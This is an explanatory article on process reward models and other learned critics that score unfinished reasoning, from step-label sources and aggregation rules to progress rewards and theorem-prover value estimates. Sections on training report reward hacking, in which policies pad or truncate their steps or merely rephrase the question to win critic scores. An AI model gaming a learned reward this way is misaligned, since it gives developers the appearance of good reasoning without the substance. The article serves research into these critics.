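# How Reliable Are Learned Critics That Score Unfinished Reasoning?

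## Critics that score reasoning before it is finished

A learned critic is a model trained to score reasoning. Some critics score only finished work, while others take a problem and the first few steps of a solution and return a score before the rest exists. Theorem provers have used these early scores since about 2018 to decide which partial proofs to pursue, and developers of language models now use them to choose, guide and train step-by-step reasoning in ordinary prose.

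A program can compare a final answer with an answer key, but half a solution has no final answer to compare. It may be free of mistakes and still lead nowhere, or it may contain a slip that its writer will notice two lines later. Developers need thousands of guesses about how good such partial solutions are, so they train a model, called a critic, to make them.

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) had a language model write 256 solutions to a question from a Hungarian national exam. An arithmetic sequence starts at 18, and its first six terms have the same sum as its first seven. The task is to find the thirteenth term, which is −18 because the seventh term must be zero and the sequence therefore falls by 3 each time. The model that writes the reasoning is called the *policy*, and a *step* is whatever unit the developers cut the text into, often one line. In one attempt, the policy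 named the common difference *d* in Step 1, then added up the first six terms in Step 2 and got 90 + 15*d* instead of 108 + 15*d*. The problem plus those two steps is a *prefix*. A *process reward model* (PRM) is a critic that scores each step from the prefix that ends there. The PRM in this experiment gave Step 1 a score of 0.99, Step 2 a score of 0.53, and Step 9, where the attempt ended with the answer −8, a score of 0.38. An *outcome reward model* is a critic that gives one score to a finished solution. The one in this experiment gave the wrong solution 0.84 and a correct one 0.73. Wang and colleagues picked this case to show their PRM at its best, so it is useful for illustrating the terms but is weak evidence of how reliable PRMs are.

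### Where the step labels come from

A process reward model (PRM) needs a label for every step of a solution, whereas an outcome reward model needs only one label per solution, which takes almost no work to get from an answer key. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that solutions in two common test sets average 7.1 and 13.4 steps, so the labelling work for a PRM is several times larger. The step labels come from people, sampled continuations, or another language model acting as judge.

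The best-known human labels come from OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2024; first circulated in 2023). Labellers read a GPT-4-based model's solutions to problems from MATH, a set of hard school-level competition problems. They marked each step positive, neutral or negative, and in the main phase they stopped at the first negative step. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

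The paper gives no price for the labelling, but the team collected nearly 1.1 million labels before filtering. To work on the main phase, labellers had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of a 30-question screening test. The team then kept mixing control questions into their work and removed people whose quality slipped. To get more out of each hour, it mostly showed labellers solutions that ended in a wrong answer but that the current critic rated highly, because the critic had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. In a smaller simulation, where a large critic provided the labels instead of people, this kind of selection made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient as choosing solutions at random.

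Wang and colleagues labelled steps without human annotators. For each step, they had a model write eight continuations from the prefix that ended there and compared each final answer with the answer key. The fraction of continuations that reach the right answer is called a *Monte Carlo label*. For training, they used a coarser version, which counts a step as good if at least one continuation succeeds. This method takes a lot of computing time, because a five-step solution needs forty continuations and they labelled about 440,000 solutions. They still estimated that it cost much less than human annotation.

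The labels are noisy. When Wang and colleagues annotated 160 steps of grade-school problems by hand, the coarse labels matched their judgement 86% of the time with four continuations, and less often with more. The decline makes sense because each extra continuation is another chance to reach the right answer from a bad step. Even so, a critic trained on these labels was better at picking solutions to MATH problems than one trained on PRM800K. The comparison was uneven, though, because the automatic dataset was four times the size and its solutions resembled the ones under test, while PRM800K's solutions came from GPT-4.

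The remaining source of labels is a language model that grades the steps against written instructions. The rubric in *VersaPRM* (2025), for example, requires a GOOD step to be correct, easy to verify, appropriate in its context and reasonable as a direction. A step that heads the wrong way still passes if it represents a logical approach, but a correct step that would take extensive effort to verify is labelled BAD. A critic trained on such labels will tend to accept sensible dead ends and mark down correct but laborious calculations.

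Labeling reasoning with a judge takes less computation than labeling it by sampling. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives formulas for both. The judge's computation grows with the amount of text it has to read, while the computation for sampling from a tree of partial solutions grows with the number of problems times the number of candidates times the number of points from which the model must continue writing. A judge also needs no answer key, which matters in fields like law or philosophy, but its labels can't be better than its own understanding of the subject.

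Most later work still builds on PRM800K or *Math-Shepherd*. By mid-2026, according to Zheng and colleagues, automatic pipelines supply most of the data, often starting from a small human-made seed, and some teams use human labelers only where the automatic signals are uncertain. Other teams take step labels from formal verification tools. Critics have spread to code, web agents, robotics and medicine, and *BioPRM* (2026) trains one to check biological protocols step by step. But *PRO-Step* (2026), which builds a critic for reasoning over retrieved documents, reports that research is still concentrated on formal reasoning, where logic determines whether a step is correct.

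### What the scores are for

Developers use these critics to pick among finished solutions, guide a search, and supply reward in training. A critic that is good enough for picking may fail badly in training, because training optimizes harder against the critic's scores, which makes its mistakes matter more.

*Best-of-N* is the least demanding use of a critic. The policy writes N solutions without influence from the critic, and the developer keeps the one the critic scores highest. Lightman and colleagues sampled 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out MATH problems. Their process reward model (PRM) picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for their outcome reward model and 69.6% for a majority vote over final answers. On one trigonometry problem, the policy succeeded once in a thousand tries, and the PRM still picked a valid solution.

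Some pressure exists even here, because a larger N gives the critic more chances to score a wrong solution as good (a *false positive*). On the easiest fifth of the problems, the outcome reward model of Lightman and colleagues did slightly worse as N grew, while the PRM did not. The critic's size also matters. When Wang and colleagues used a small critic to pick among a large policy's solutions, it did worse than majority voting.

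*Guided search* uses the critic while the policy is still writing. In beam search, the policy proposes several next steps, the critic scores the resulting prefixes, and the program extends the best few and drops the rest. An outcome reward model is often useless for this because it was trained on complete solutions. In guided search, the critic's errors affect what the policy writes. If the critic gives a sound prefix a low score (a *false negative*), beam search discards every solution that would have continued from it. Liu and colleagues distinguish this irreversible pruning from methods such as Monte Carlo tree search, which can return to a branch they passed over but require more computation.

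Training is the hardest test of a critic. The developer rewards the policy for each step according to the critic's score, and adjusts the policy to make high-scoring steps more likely. Wang and colleagues did this with Mistral-7B, a small open model, and its accuracy on MATH rose from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% when the reward came from an outcome model. Before this training, picking solutions with the critic was about two points more accurate than majority voting on a 500-problem subset of MATH, but afterwards it was about one point less accurate. Wang and colleagues suspect that the critic was no longer strong enough for the improved policy.

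A policy trained on a critic's scores learns to produce more of whatever the critic overrates, a failure known as *reward hacking*. *VeriGate* (2026) calls naive reliance on process reward models (PRMs) as the main reward "problematic" for this reason. Liu and colleagues cite policies that padded their work with correct but unnecessary steps, or cut it to almost none, without getting more answers right. They also cite an experiment in which training collapsed when a PRM supplied the only reward. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) favors replacing the critic, wherever possible, with a programmed check that makes no predictions.

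Liu and colleagues conclude that PRMs often beat outcome models at selection and search, but that their advantage in training is unclear. Lightman and colleagues deliberately did not use the critic to train their policy, so the good results in *Let's Verify Step by Step* are not evidence about training.

### From step scores to one score

To compare whole solutions, a developer has to reduce each solution's PRM step scores to one number using an *aggregation rule*. The rule may take the last step's score, the minimum, the product or the mean. The table applies each rule to the two exam solutions, using the four step scores that Wang and colleagues printed for each, and to two made-up solutions. In one made-up solution, the scores dip and recover (0.95, 0.30, 0.95, 0.95), and in the other, every step scores 0.75.

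| Rule | Correct exam solution | Wrong exam solution | Dip and recovery | Steady 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.93 | 0.38 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Minimum | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Product | 0.67 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Mean | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

All four rules give the right result on the exam question. For the made-up pair, the last score and the mean give the higher rank to the solution that dipped, while the minimum and the product give it to the steady one. The choice of rule can therefore determine whether low scores in the middle make a solution lose, even with the same critic and scores.

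If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier steps are, the product of the scores is the probability that every step is correct. Lightman and colleagues used the product for that reason, and *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) does the same. The product also penalises length, since ten steps at 0.95 multiply to 0.60 and twenty to 0.36. Wang and colleagues used the minimum score instead. The difference in results can be small. On the 1,860-sample test, the product gave 78.2% and the minimum 77.6%. Liu and colleagues report a later comparison in which the best rule seemed to depend on how the developers had built the critic.

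### Bare numbers and written checks

Critics also differ in what they produce before the score. A *discriminative* critic produces only the score. It computes *r* = σ(*f*(*x*, *s*)), where *x* is the problem, *s* the steps so far, *f* the trained network, and σ a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. This design takes little compute because it can score every step of a solution in one pass.

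A *generative* critic writes out a check of the step, in words and sometimes in code that it runs, and then gives a verdict. The score is usually *r* = exp(*q*_yes) / (exp(*q*_yes) + exp(*q*_no)), where *q*_yes and *q*_no are the model's raw scores for "yes" and "no" as the next word of its verdict. Some papers use the term more loosely, for any critic whose score comes from predicting a special word, even if it writes no check.

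The written check seems to help. In comparisons collected by Liu and colleagues, generative critics were better at picking solutions than score-only critics built from the same base model, in one case by roughly 87% to 80% on a subset of MATH. Generative critics are also slower and use more computation, and Liu and colleagues cite work suggesting that sampling more solutions can be a better use of that computation. But a person can read the check to see what the critic objected to, which a score such as 0.53 does not show.

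There are three objections to learned critics that score unfinished reasoning. The first is that they lower the score for useful detours, which help to find the answer but are not part of the final argument. The second is that they reward premature confidence, which means stating a conclusion before the steps so far support it. The third is that training on their scores leads models to omit backtracking from their written reasoning, even when they have tried and rejected an approach.

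## What a score on an unfinished argument can mean

All three objections depend on what a step score is supposed to mean. Suppose the policy makes a mistake halfway through a solution and later corrects it. A low score at that point is accurate if it is meant to indicate that the text so far contains a mistake, but inaccurate if it is meant to predict whether the final answer will be correct and the policy usually corrects such mistakes.

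Researchers often don't distinguish the two meanings. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes in a footnote that some papers use "PRM" for a model that judges whether each step is correct, while others use it for a model that estimates the chance of a correct final answer. *FunPRM* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026), which builds a critic for code, calls the critic's output a "correctness score" but defines it as the likelihood that the partial solution will lead to a correct answer.

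### Six readings of one solution

The fifty odd numbers from 1 to 99 add up to 2,500, because they form 25 pairs that each sum to 100. In Step 1 of an invented solution, the policy computes the shorter sums 1, 1 + 3 and 1 + 3 + 5, gets 1, 4 and 9, and guesses that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*². In Step 2, it pairs the first number with the last, the second with the second-last and so on, but it counts 49 pairs and gets 4,900. In Step 3, it finds that this doesn't match the 50² = 2,500 given by the pattern, so it recounts the pairs, finds 25 and gets 2,500. In Step 4, it gives 2,500 as the answer.

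A step is *locally correct* if what it asserts is true and follows from the problem and the earlier steps. The label *c*_t is 1 if step *t* passes this test and 0 if it fails. Step 1 passes because it only states a suspicion, and Step 2 fails. The definition is ambiguous for steps that follow a mistake. If the policy had halved 4,900 in Step 3 and got 2,450, one labeller might pass the step because the division is right, and another might fail it because the result is false.

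*Prefix correctness* avoids that argument by grading everything written so far: *C*_t = *c*_1 × *c*_2 × ... × *c*_t. One zero makes every later product zero, so even correct steps after an error get a grade of zero. These grades are called *first-error labels* because they change from good to bad at the first mistake and stay bad.

*Value* is a prediction of how likely a given policy is to reach the right answer if it continues from the problem *x* and the first *t* steps. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as *q*_t = Pr(final answer correct | *x*, *s*_1, ..., *s*_t). For the sum, suppose that the value is 0.70 before Step 1 and then 0.75, 0.40, 0.95 and 1.00 after the four steps. Nobody can observe these numbers directly, and a Monte Carlo label (*K* successes in *N* continuations) is only a rough estimate when *N* is small. Eight continuations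 from the end of Step 2 would give a label of 0.25, 0.375 or 0.5 about seven times in ten, and a label further from 0.40 otherwise. Li and colleagues therefore train their critic on the counts and have it predict its own uncertainty.

*Value under the best possible continuation* is the highest value that any policy π could have from the same prefix: *v*_t = max over π of *q*_t(π). In ordinary prose this is 1 until the solution ends, because a writer can always say that the last step was wrong and start again. It is informative only where steps are binding, as when a proof command has replaced a true goal with a false one and the program may not go back.

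*Math-Shepherd*'s coarse labels roughly approximate this best-case value, since a prefix gets a positive label if at least one sampled continuation succeeds. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) writes these labels as a maximum over the sampled continuations. With N continuations, a prefix with value *q* gets a positive label with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)^N. For the miscounted pairs in Step 2, with *q* = 0.40 and eight continuations, this probability is 98%.

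*Progress* is how much a step changes the value, *q*_t − *q*_(t−1). *GenPRM* (2025) uses the ratio *q*_t / *q*_(t−1) instead, which favours steps taken from unpromising positions. For example, a step that raises the chance of success from 0.02 to 0.06 triples it but adds only 0.04.

*Distance* is the number of steps left. After step *t* of a finished solution with *T* steps, it is *T* − *t*, but a critic given only a prefix has to estimate it.

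| After | Step correct | Prefix correct | Value | Best-case value | Progress | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1: small cases | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | +0.05 | 3 |
| Step 2: 49 pairs | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 1 | −0.35 | 2 |
| Step 3: 25 pairs | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 1 | +0.55 | 1 |
| Step 4: answer | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1 | +0.05 | 0 |

The readings differ most on Step 3. It has the highest progress score of any step in the solution, is locally correct, and leaves the policy almost certain to succeed, but its prefix-correctness score is zero. If a critic trained on first-error labels scores it near zero, that score is consistent with the critic's training data.

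Step 2 is a mistake by four of the six measures. It does not affect the best-case value, and it improves distance because the solution is one step closer to its end. If the policy had accepted 4,900, it would have been one step from finishing with the wrong answer. Distance also differs from value when nothing has gone wrong. A solution can be thirty routine lines from its end and almost certain to get there, or one line from its end but unlikely to finish because the policy rarely finds that line.

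If the score measures progress, step 4 scores as low as the tentative first step even though it gives the correct final answer, because almost no progress was left to make.

### The assumption that errors persist

In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) apply the rule that a prefix never recovers from an error. They call a step erroneous if its conclusion is false or does not follow from what came before. They argue that later steps inherit the error, which makes the correctness of each later step ill-defined, so they label prefixes instead of steps. Their label *y* is 1 for a prefix that contains an error and 0 otherwise, the reverse of the table above, so the rule becomes *y*_(t+1) ≥ *y*_t.

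The rule that a solution is only as good as its worst prefix lets researchers train a critic without step labels. Under this rule, a correct final answer implies that every prefix was free of errors, and a wrong one implies that at least one was not. The critic gives each prefix a probability of error, and a formula combines these probabilities into one number, with more weight on the prefixes that look worst. Training adjusts the critic until that number matches whether the final answer was right.

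Jia and colleagues tested the result on ProcessBench, a set of about 3,400 solutions in which people marked the first mistake, if there was one. A critic has to find that exact step in flawed solutions and clear the solutions that have no mistakes. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on the two kinds, so a high score requires doing well on both. Their critic had an average F1 of 40.2, compared with 27.8 for a critic trained from the same base model on the coarse Monte Carlo labels for the same solutions.

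The sum-of-odd-numbers example violates the assumption. Its final answer is right, so this training method would treat all four prefixes as clean, including the one that ends in 49 pairs, even though the last three are erroneous by the definition of prefix correctness. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption fails when a policy backtracks or reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning.

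In a separate experiment with human-labelled data, up to 20% of the correct training solutions were replaced with flawed ones still labelled "correct", to measure how much mislabelling hurts. F1 on ProcessBench fell only from 64.3 to 62.0. But ProcessBench also uses first-error labels, so this experiment can't show whether the critic scores corrections fairly.

They suggest handling backtracking by removing whatever the writer has retracted and scoring only the argument that remains. After Step 3, the count of 49 pairs would disappear, and the prefix-correctness column in the table would read 1, 0, 1, 1. They did not test this. A person or another model would also have to decide which statements the writer had withdrawn, which is often unclear in loosely written reasoning.

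### Value depends on who continues

Correctness depends only on the text, while value also depends on the policy that continues it. A strong policy that rechecks its counting might recover from the 49 pairs nine times in ten, while a weak one might copy 4,900 into the answer almost every time. A weak policy can also fail after a flawless prefix if the next step is too hard for it. *SCAN* (2025) concludes that a critic trained on Monte Carlo labels estimates only the potential of the model that wrote the continuations.

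This affects many labels in practice. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) had two completion models of similar size label the same 1,000 solutions, and the models gave the same label to only 79% of steps. Some of the disagreement must be due to chance, because a prefix with a value of 0.08 gets a positive coarse label about half the time with eight continuations.

*Athena* (2025) makes the labels depend less on the choice of completion model by keeping only the steps that a weak and a strong model label alike. But this filter also removes sound steps that only the strong model can build on, and mistakes that only the strong model can repair. The critic then trains on few steps whose value doesn't match their correctness.

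Training the policy can make the critic's scores outdated, because the critic's labels describe the policy as it was before training. This may partly explain why *Math-Shepherd*'s critic lost its lead over majority voting once the policy had improved.

### Scoring progress under a separate policy

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, make use of this dependence. They want a critic that leads to more right final answers, and they doubt that grading the correctness of steps is the best way to get one, because a policy may need to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps on its way to a solution. They propose to reward progress and to measure it with a second policy, which they call the *prover*. (It is a language model that completes solutions in prose, not a theorem prover.)

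They object that value mixes the quality of a step with the quality of the prefix it started from. In one of their examples, a beam search has to choose between two steps. The first starts from a promising prefix and lowers the chance of success by 0.05, while the second starts from a less promising prefix and raises it by 0.20. Ranking by value keeps the first step, even though only the second made success more likely.

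Value also causes trouble as a training reward if the developer adds it up over steps. The four values in the sum of odd numbers total 3.10, and the policy could get another 0.95 by repeating Step 3 in other words. When Setlur and colleagues used value under a strong prover as the reward, the policy ended up only rephrasing the question. If the reward were progress, the change in value at each step, a repeated step would add nothing. The four progress scores total 0.30, which is the rise in value from 0.70 to 1.00. Making a deliberate mistake and then fixing it wouldn't increase the total either, at least if the critic's estimates are exact. Step 2 lowers the value by 0.35 and Step 3 raises it by 0.55, for the same net gain of 0.20 as a single step from 0.75 to 0.95.

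*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) gives a small example in which maximising value leads to the wrong route. The first route can end in a reward of 1, and the second in a reward of at most 2/3. The policy used to measure value plays the first route badly and gets 0 there, but gets 1/2 on the second. A learner that maximises the sum of values therefore picks the second route, because 1/2 + 2/3 is more than 0 + 1. A learner that maximises progress correctly picks the first, because the progress scores on each route add up to its true reward, 1 for the first and 2/3 for the second.

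The prover has to differ from the policy being trained. Standard reinforcement learning already computes each step's progress under the current policy from final outcomes, so adding it again gives an equivalent update. Setlur and colleagues therefore score each step as *q*_t(π) + α[*q*_t(μ) − *q*_(t−1)(μ)], where π is the policy being trained, μ is the prover and α is the weight on progress.

The prover must also be neither too strong nor too weak. A very strong prover succeeds from almost any prefix and a very weak one from almost none, so hardly any step changes their chances. They analyze this for *best-of-K* provers, which write *K* continuations with the original policy and submit a correct one if there is one. Such a prover has a value of 1 − (1 − *q*)^K, where *q* is the original policy's value. The table applies the formula to the miscount in Step 2, which lowers *q* from 0.75 to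 0.40, and to a made-up good step on a hard problem, which raises *q* from 0.02 to 0.05.

| *K* | Progress of the miscount | Progress of the good step on a hard problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.35 | +0.03 |
| 4 | −0.13 | +0.11 |
| 32 | 0.00 | +0.33 |
| 256 | 0.00 | +0.01 |

The extra attempts only hide the mistake on the easy sum, but on the hard problem they make a useful step much easier to notice, until the prover is so strong that it would have succeeded without that step. The best prover therefore depends on how hard the problem is for the policy.

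Setlur and colleagues tested the method on MATH with Gemma models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Beam search with the combined score was more than 8% more accurate than choosing among finished solutions with an outcome reward model. It was about eight times as compute-efficient as beam search guided by value alone. This second comparison tests more directly what the score should mean. With the smallest policy, a best-of-4 prover did better than best-of-2 or best-of-32. Search with the 27-billion-parameter policy worked better when the 9-billion-parameter model was the prover than when the policy was its own prover.

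In reinforcement learning, adding progress to the outcome reward raised test accuracy by more than 7% over the outcome reward alone, and training needed about a sixth as many samples to reach the same accuracy. These results all combine progress with value or with final outcomes, so they are not evidence that progress would work as the only reward.

### Predicting success and finding mistakes

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* that a PRM is meant to find mistakes, while a value model predicts how a solution will turn out. They argue that developers who train PRMs on Monte Carlo labels are unintentionally building value models. These labels are sometimes wrong about whether a step is correct, because the completion model may reach the right answer from a wrong step or fail to reach it from a right one.

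To test this, Zhang and colleagues labelled the same 860,000 solutions with two methods and trained a critic on each set of labels. The Monte Carlo method used eight continuations per step, and the other method used a large language model as a judge. They trained a third critic on about 264,000 examples from PRM800K, the human-labelled dataset. On ProcessBench, the average F1 was 40.1 for the Monte Carlo critic, 46.5 for the judge-trained critic and 56.5 for the human-trained critic. The human labels are for different solutions, so the comparison between the first two critics is cleaner.

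The breakdown by difficulty fits their explanation. The Monte Carlo critic was the best of the three on grade-school problems, probably because a competent model nearly always succeeds from a sound step on such problems, so value and correctness almost coincide. On olympiad problems, it accepted only 41% of the error-free solutions, compared with 87% for the human-trained critic and 97% for the judge-trained one. One would expect this if the completion model often failed from sound steps and the critic learned to treat difficulty as error.

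The same problem may explain why lenient labels worked best. As Zhang and colleagues required more of the eight continuations to succeed before counting a step as good, the resulting critics got worse. A stricter rule catches more mistakes that the policy can repair, such as the miscounted pairs, but it also mislabels more sound steps on hard problems as bad.

Their remedy was to keep a solution only if the judge and the Monte Carlo labels agreed on where the first error was. This kept about 40% of the data, and a critic trained on it found errors roughly as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) instead trains one critic with separate labels for correctness and value.

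How a developer should combine step scores also depends on what the scores mean. Multiplying them suits scores for the correctness of each step. It doesn't suit values, which estimate the policy's chance of success, because each value already accounts for the steps written so far and those still to come, so multiplying counts the same steps repeatedly. Ten steps with a value of 0.5 each give a product of about 0.001, even though the policy still has an even chance of success. Zhang and colleagues found that the last score worked best for critics trained on Monte Carlo labels, while the product or the minimum worked better for critics trained on human or judge labels.

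When the task was to pick one of eight solutions instead of finding errors, the order of the three critics reversed. The Monte Carlo critic averaged 65.9% over seven test sets, the judge-trained critic 65.3% and the human-trained critic 64.9%, even though this comparison used the product of the step scores. The gaps are small, and a majority vote beat all three with 66.2%. But this test marks the chosen solution only by its final answer, so it does not penalise a critic for missing a mistake that left the answer correct.

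Some ProcessBench solutions contain a wrong step but still end with the right answer. A critic trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s labels found the wrong step in 3.8% of these solutions, averaged over four problem sets, while a critic trained on PRM800K from the same base model found it in 38.2%. When the two critics chose among eight solutions, their results differed by less than one point. A critic can therefore be about as reliable as another for choosing an answer and still mislead anyone who takes a high score to mean that the reasoning is sound.

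## How theorem provers estimate whether a partial proof can be completed

A theorem prover searches for a proof that a computer can check. The checking program catches any invalid step, so the prover's critic only has to estimate value, the chance that the policy will complete the proof from its current state. Success is also easy to establish, because the program checks the finished proof and a wrong argument can't pass by luck.

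### Goals, tactics and the kernel

Lean is a programming language in which people write proofs for a computer to check. A *goal* is a statement to prove, together with the facts that the proof may use. Lample, Lachaux and colleagues (2022), in *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving*, illustrate this with a small theorem about natural numbers: if *n* ≤ *m*, then *n* + *k* ≤ *m* + *k*. In current Lean syntax, a proof looks like this:

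```
example (n m k : Nat) (h : n ≤ m) : n + k ≤ m + k := by
  induction k with
  | zero => exact h
  | succ k ih =>
    apply Nat.succ_le_succ
    exact ih
```

A *tactic* is a command that closes a goal or replaces it with subgoals. Here, `induction k` leaves two subgoals. The first is the case *k* = 0, which `exact h` closes because *n* + 0 ≤ *m* + 0 amounts to the given fact *h*. The second is the step from *k* to *k* + 1, where the proof may also use the fact *ih*, that *n* + *k* ≤ *m* + *k*. The library theorem `Nat.succ_le_succ` states that if *a* ≤ *b*, then *a* + 1 ≤ *b* + 1, so the tactic `apply Nat.succ_le_succ` reduces this subgoal to *n* + *k* ≤ *m* + *k*. Then `exact ih` closes it, and the proof is complete because no goals remain.

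According to the Lean language reference, tactics build a *proof term* in the background, a full record of the argument, and a separate program called the *kernel* checks it. This means nobody has to trust the tactics themselves. Lample and colleagues run the kernel after every tactic because tactics sometimes build incorrect proofs that the kernel must reject.

The proof assistant's check of each step guarantees that the original theorem follows if the prover can close all the remaining subgoals, but those subgoals may be false. For example, Lean's `left` tactic reduces a goal of the form "P or Q" to P. If the goal is "7 is even or 7 is odd", `left` is a legal step, but it replaces a true goal with the false goal "7 is even".

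### Why the search needs a guide

A prover's policy proposes tactics, the proof assistant tries them, and the search keeps a tree of the resulting goals. The policy can always propose another tactic. Polu and Sutskever (2020), in *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, give the example of proving 3 + 2 = 5 in Metamath, a proof system whose only rule is substitution. A sensible first step is to show that both sides equal some third term, which the policy has to supply. If it supplies 4 + 1, the subgoals are 3 + 2 = 4 + 1 and 4 + 1 = 5, which is the definition of 5. If it supplies 7, the subgoals are 3 + 2 = 7 and 7 = 5. Metamath allows both choices and infinitely many others.

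Polu and Sutskever's prover, GPT-f, samples 32 tactics for each goal it expands, and in their standard tests it expands 128 goals per attempt. If every tactic left one new goal, there would be 32 goals after one step and 1,024 after two, so the search would reach its limit before expanding a tenth of the goals two steps down. Metamath proofs are much longer than two steps. In GPT-f's synthetic training data, adding numbers of up to three digits takes 19 steps on average.

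Game-playing programs such as AlphaZero also search large trees, but Lample and colleagues point out two differences. A weak move in chess or Go doesn't necessarily lose the game, so exploring it can still be informative. In theorem proving, a tactic often leaves a goal that has no proof, and all further work on that goal is wasted. A game program can also concentrate on its opponent's most likely replies, but a prover has to solve every subgoal that a tactic creates, so one false subgoal makes the tactic useless.

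### From counting goals to predicting success

*Reinforcement Learning of Theorem Proving* (Kaliszyk, Urban and colleagues, 2018) starts from a formula that needs no training. Its prover, rlCoP, assumes the theorem is false and, instead of using tactics, builds a tree in which every branch must end in a contradiction. A branch without one is an open goal, and a position with *G* open goals scores 0.95^G. One open goal gives 0.95, ten give 0.60 and fifty give 0.08. The formula crudely treats all goals as equally hard and independent, but it does steer the search towards positions with fewer open goals.

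They then replaced the formula with a learned critic, which predicts a position's value from features such as the number and size of its goals. To collect examples, the prover explored 2,000 continuations, committed to one inference, and repeated this from the new position. If the attempt ended in a proof, each position it had committed to got the label 0.99^d, where *d* is the number of inferences left in the proof. If the attempt failed, each of those positions got 0.

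These labels mix the chance of success with the distance to a proof. A position 100 inferences from a proof gets 0.37, even though the prover went on to find the proof. A position in a failed attempt gets 0, even if the prover was one inference from success when it reached its limit of 200,000.

On 2,003 problems from the Mizar library of formal mathematics, rlCoP proved 770 with no learning. Over twenty rounds of training, its best results were 856 with only a learned critic, 1,087 with only a learned policy and 1,235 with both. The critic therefore added 86 problems without a learned policy and 148 with one. With only the critic, rlCoP proved fewer problems than a standard hand-designed prover, which proved 876 with the same number of inferences.

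When Kaliszyk and colleagues replaced the final system's critic with the best one from the critic-only runs, the number of problems proved fell from 1,235 to 1,144. This is consistent with a partial proof's value depending on the policy that continues it, because the replacement critic had learned from searches without a trained policy. But it had also learned from fewer successful proofs, which could explain some of the drop.

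In a larger experiment, the full system proved 1,624 of 3,252 problems that it had not trained on, 42.1% more than the standard prover. Both provers were allowed the same number of inferences, but computing the learned scores made each inference about four times slower. The standard prover would probably still have proved fewer problems if both had been given equal time. On the smaller set of problems, it proved only 1,034 even with twenty times as many inferences.

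GPT-f, from OpenAI, introduced language models to theorem proving. Polu and Sutskever first ranked goals by *cumulative log-probability*, the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities the policy assigned to the tactics leading to a goal. If those probabilities were 0.5 and 0.2, the goal would score log 0.1. This score measures how confident the policy was about the route to a goal, not whether the goal has a proof. It also favours goals near the root, since every further tactic lowers the sum.

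Polu and Sutskever trained a critic to predict whether the search will prove a goal. They ran the prover on statements from the training set and marked each goal it produced with P if the search had proved it and N if not. A proved goal got a P even if it wasn't part of the final proof. A goal that appeared with both outcomes also got a P, much as one successful continuation is enough for a positive label in *Math-Shepherd*. They then trained the same language model that proposes tactics to predict the letter. To score a goal, they multiplied its probability of P by those of its *siblings*, the other subgoals that the same tactic created, because a proof needs all of them.

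After two rounds of collecting data and retraining, the larger GPT-f model proved 47.2% of about a thousand held-out theorems with the critic and 43.2% with the log-probability ordering. For a model about a quarter of the size, the figures were 40.7% and 38.3%. The baseline also retrained on the proofs it had found, so more training data alone doesn't explain the gain. Better ordering may not fully explain it either, because the critic also guided the searches that produced training proofs for the policy, and the shared model had an extra task to learn from.

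Overfitting did a lot of harm in these repeated rounds. Polu and Sutskever suspect that a model that is too optimistic about its training theorems explores less when searching for new proofs, and therefore collects poorer data for the next round.

### HyperTree Proof Search, step by step

Lample and colleagues kept the word prediction but changed how the search uses it. Their critic takes a goal and predicts one of two words, PROVABLE or UNPROVABLE. Its score is the probability it assigns to PROVABLE. The search then repeats three operations until it finds a proof or uses up its budget.

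**Selection.** Starting from the theorem, the search chooses a tactic for each goal it has already expanded, follows that tactic to its subgoals, and continues until it reaches goals that it has solved or not yet expanded. Where a tactic leaves several subgoals, the search follows all of them, so it selects a whole partial proof and not a single path. If the policy and the proof assistant could close every open goal in this selection, the theorem would have a complete proof. In Metamath and Lean, the search picks the tactic *t* with the highest

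*Q*(*g*, *t*) + *c* · *P*(*t* | *g*) · √(Σ*N*) / (1 + *N*(*g*, *t*)).

*Q* is the average value that the search has recorded for tactic *t* at goal *g*, *P* is the policy's probability for that tactic, *N*(*g*, *t*) is the number of times the search has selected it, Σ*N* is the total over all tactics at that goal, and *c* is a constant. The full formula also counts selections still in progress. The choice of tactic depends mostly on *P* at first and mostly on *Q* as selections accumulate.

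During expansion, the policy proposes tactics for each unexpanded goal, and the proof assistant tries them. A goal becomes *solved* if some tactic closes it or leaves only solved subgoals. It becomes *invalid* if every tactic sampled for it fails or leads to an invalid subgoal. Otherwise, it stays unsolved.

Back-propagation starts at the edge of the selected partial proof, where a solved goal gets the value 1, an invalid goal gets 0, and any other goal gets its value from the critic. It then works back towards the theorem, giving each parent the product of its children's values.

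Suppose a tactic splits a theorem into goals A and B. Further tactics reduce A to A1 and A2, and B to B1. The search has solved A1, which therefore scores 1, and the critic gives A2 a score of 0.1 and B1 a score of 0.6. Then A gets 1 × 0.1 = 0.1, B gets 0.6, and the theorem gets 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06.

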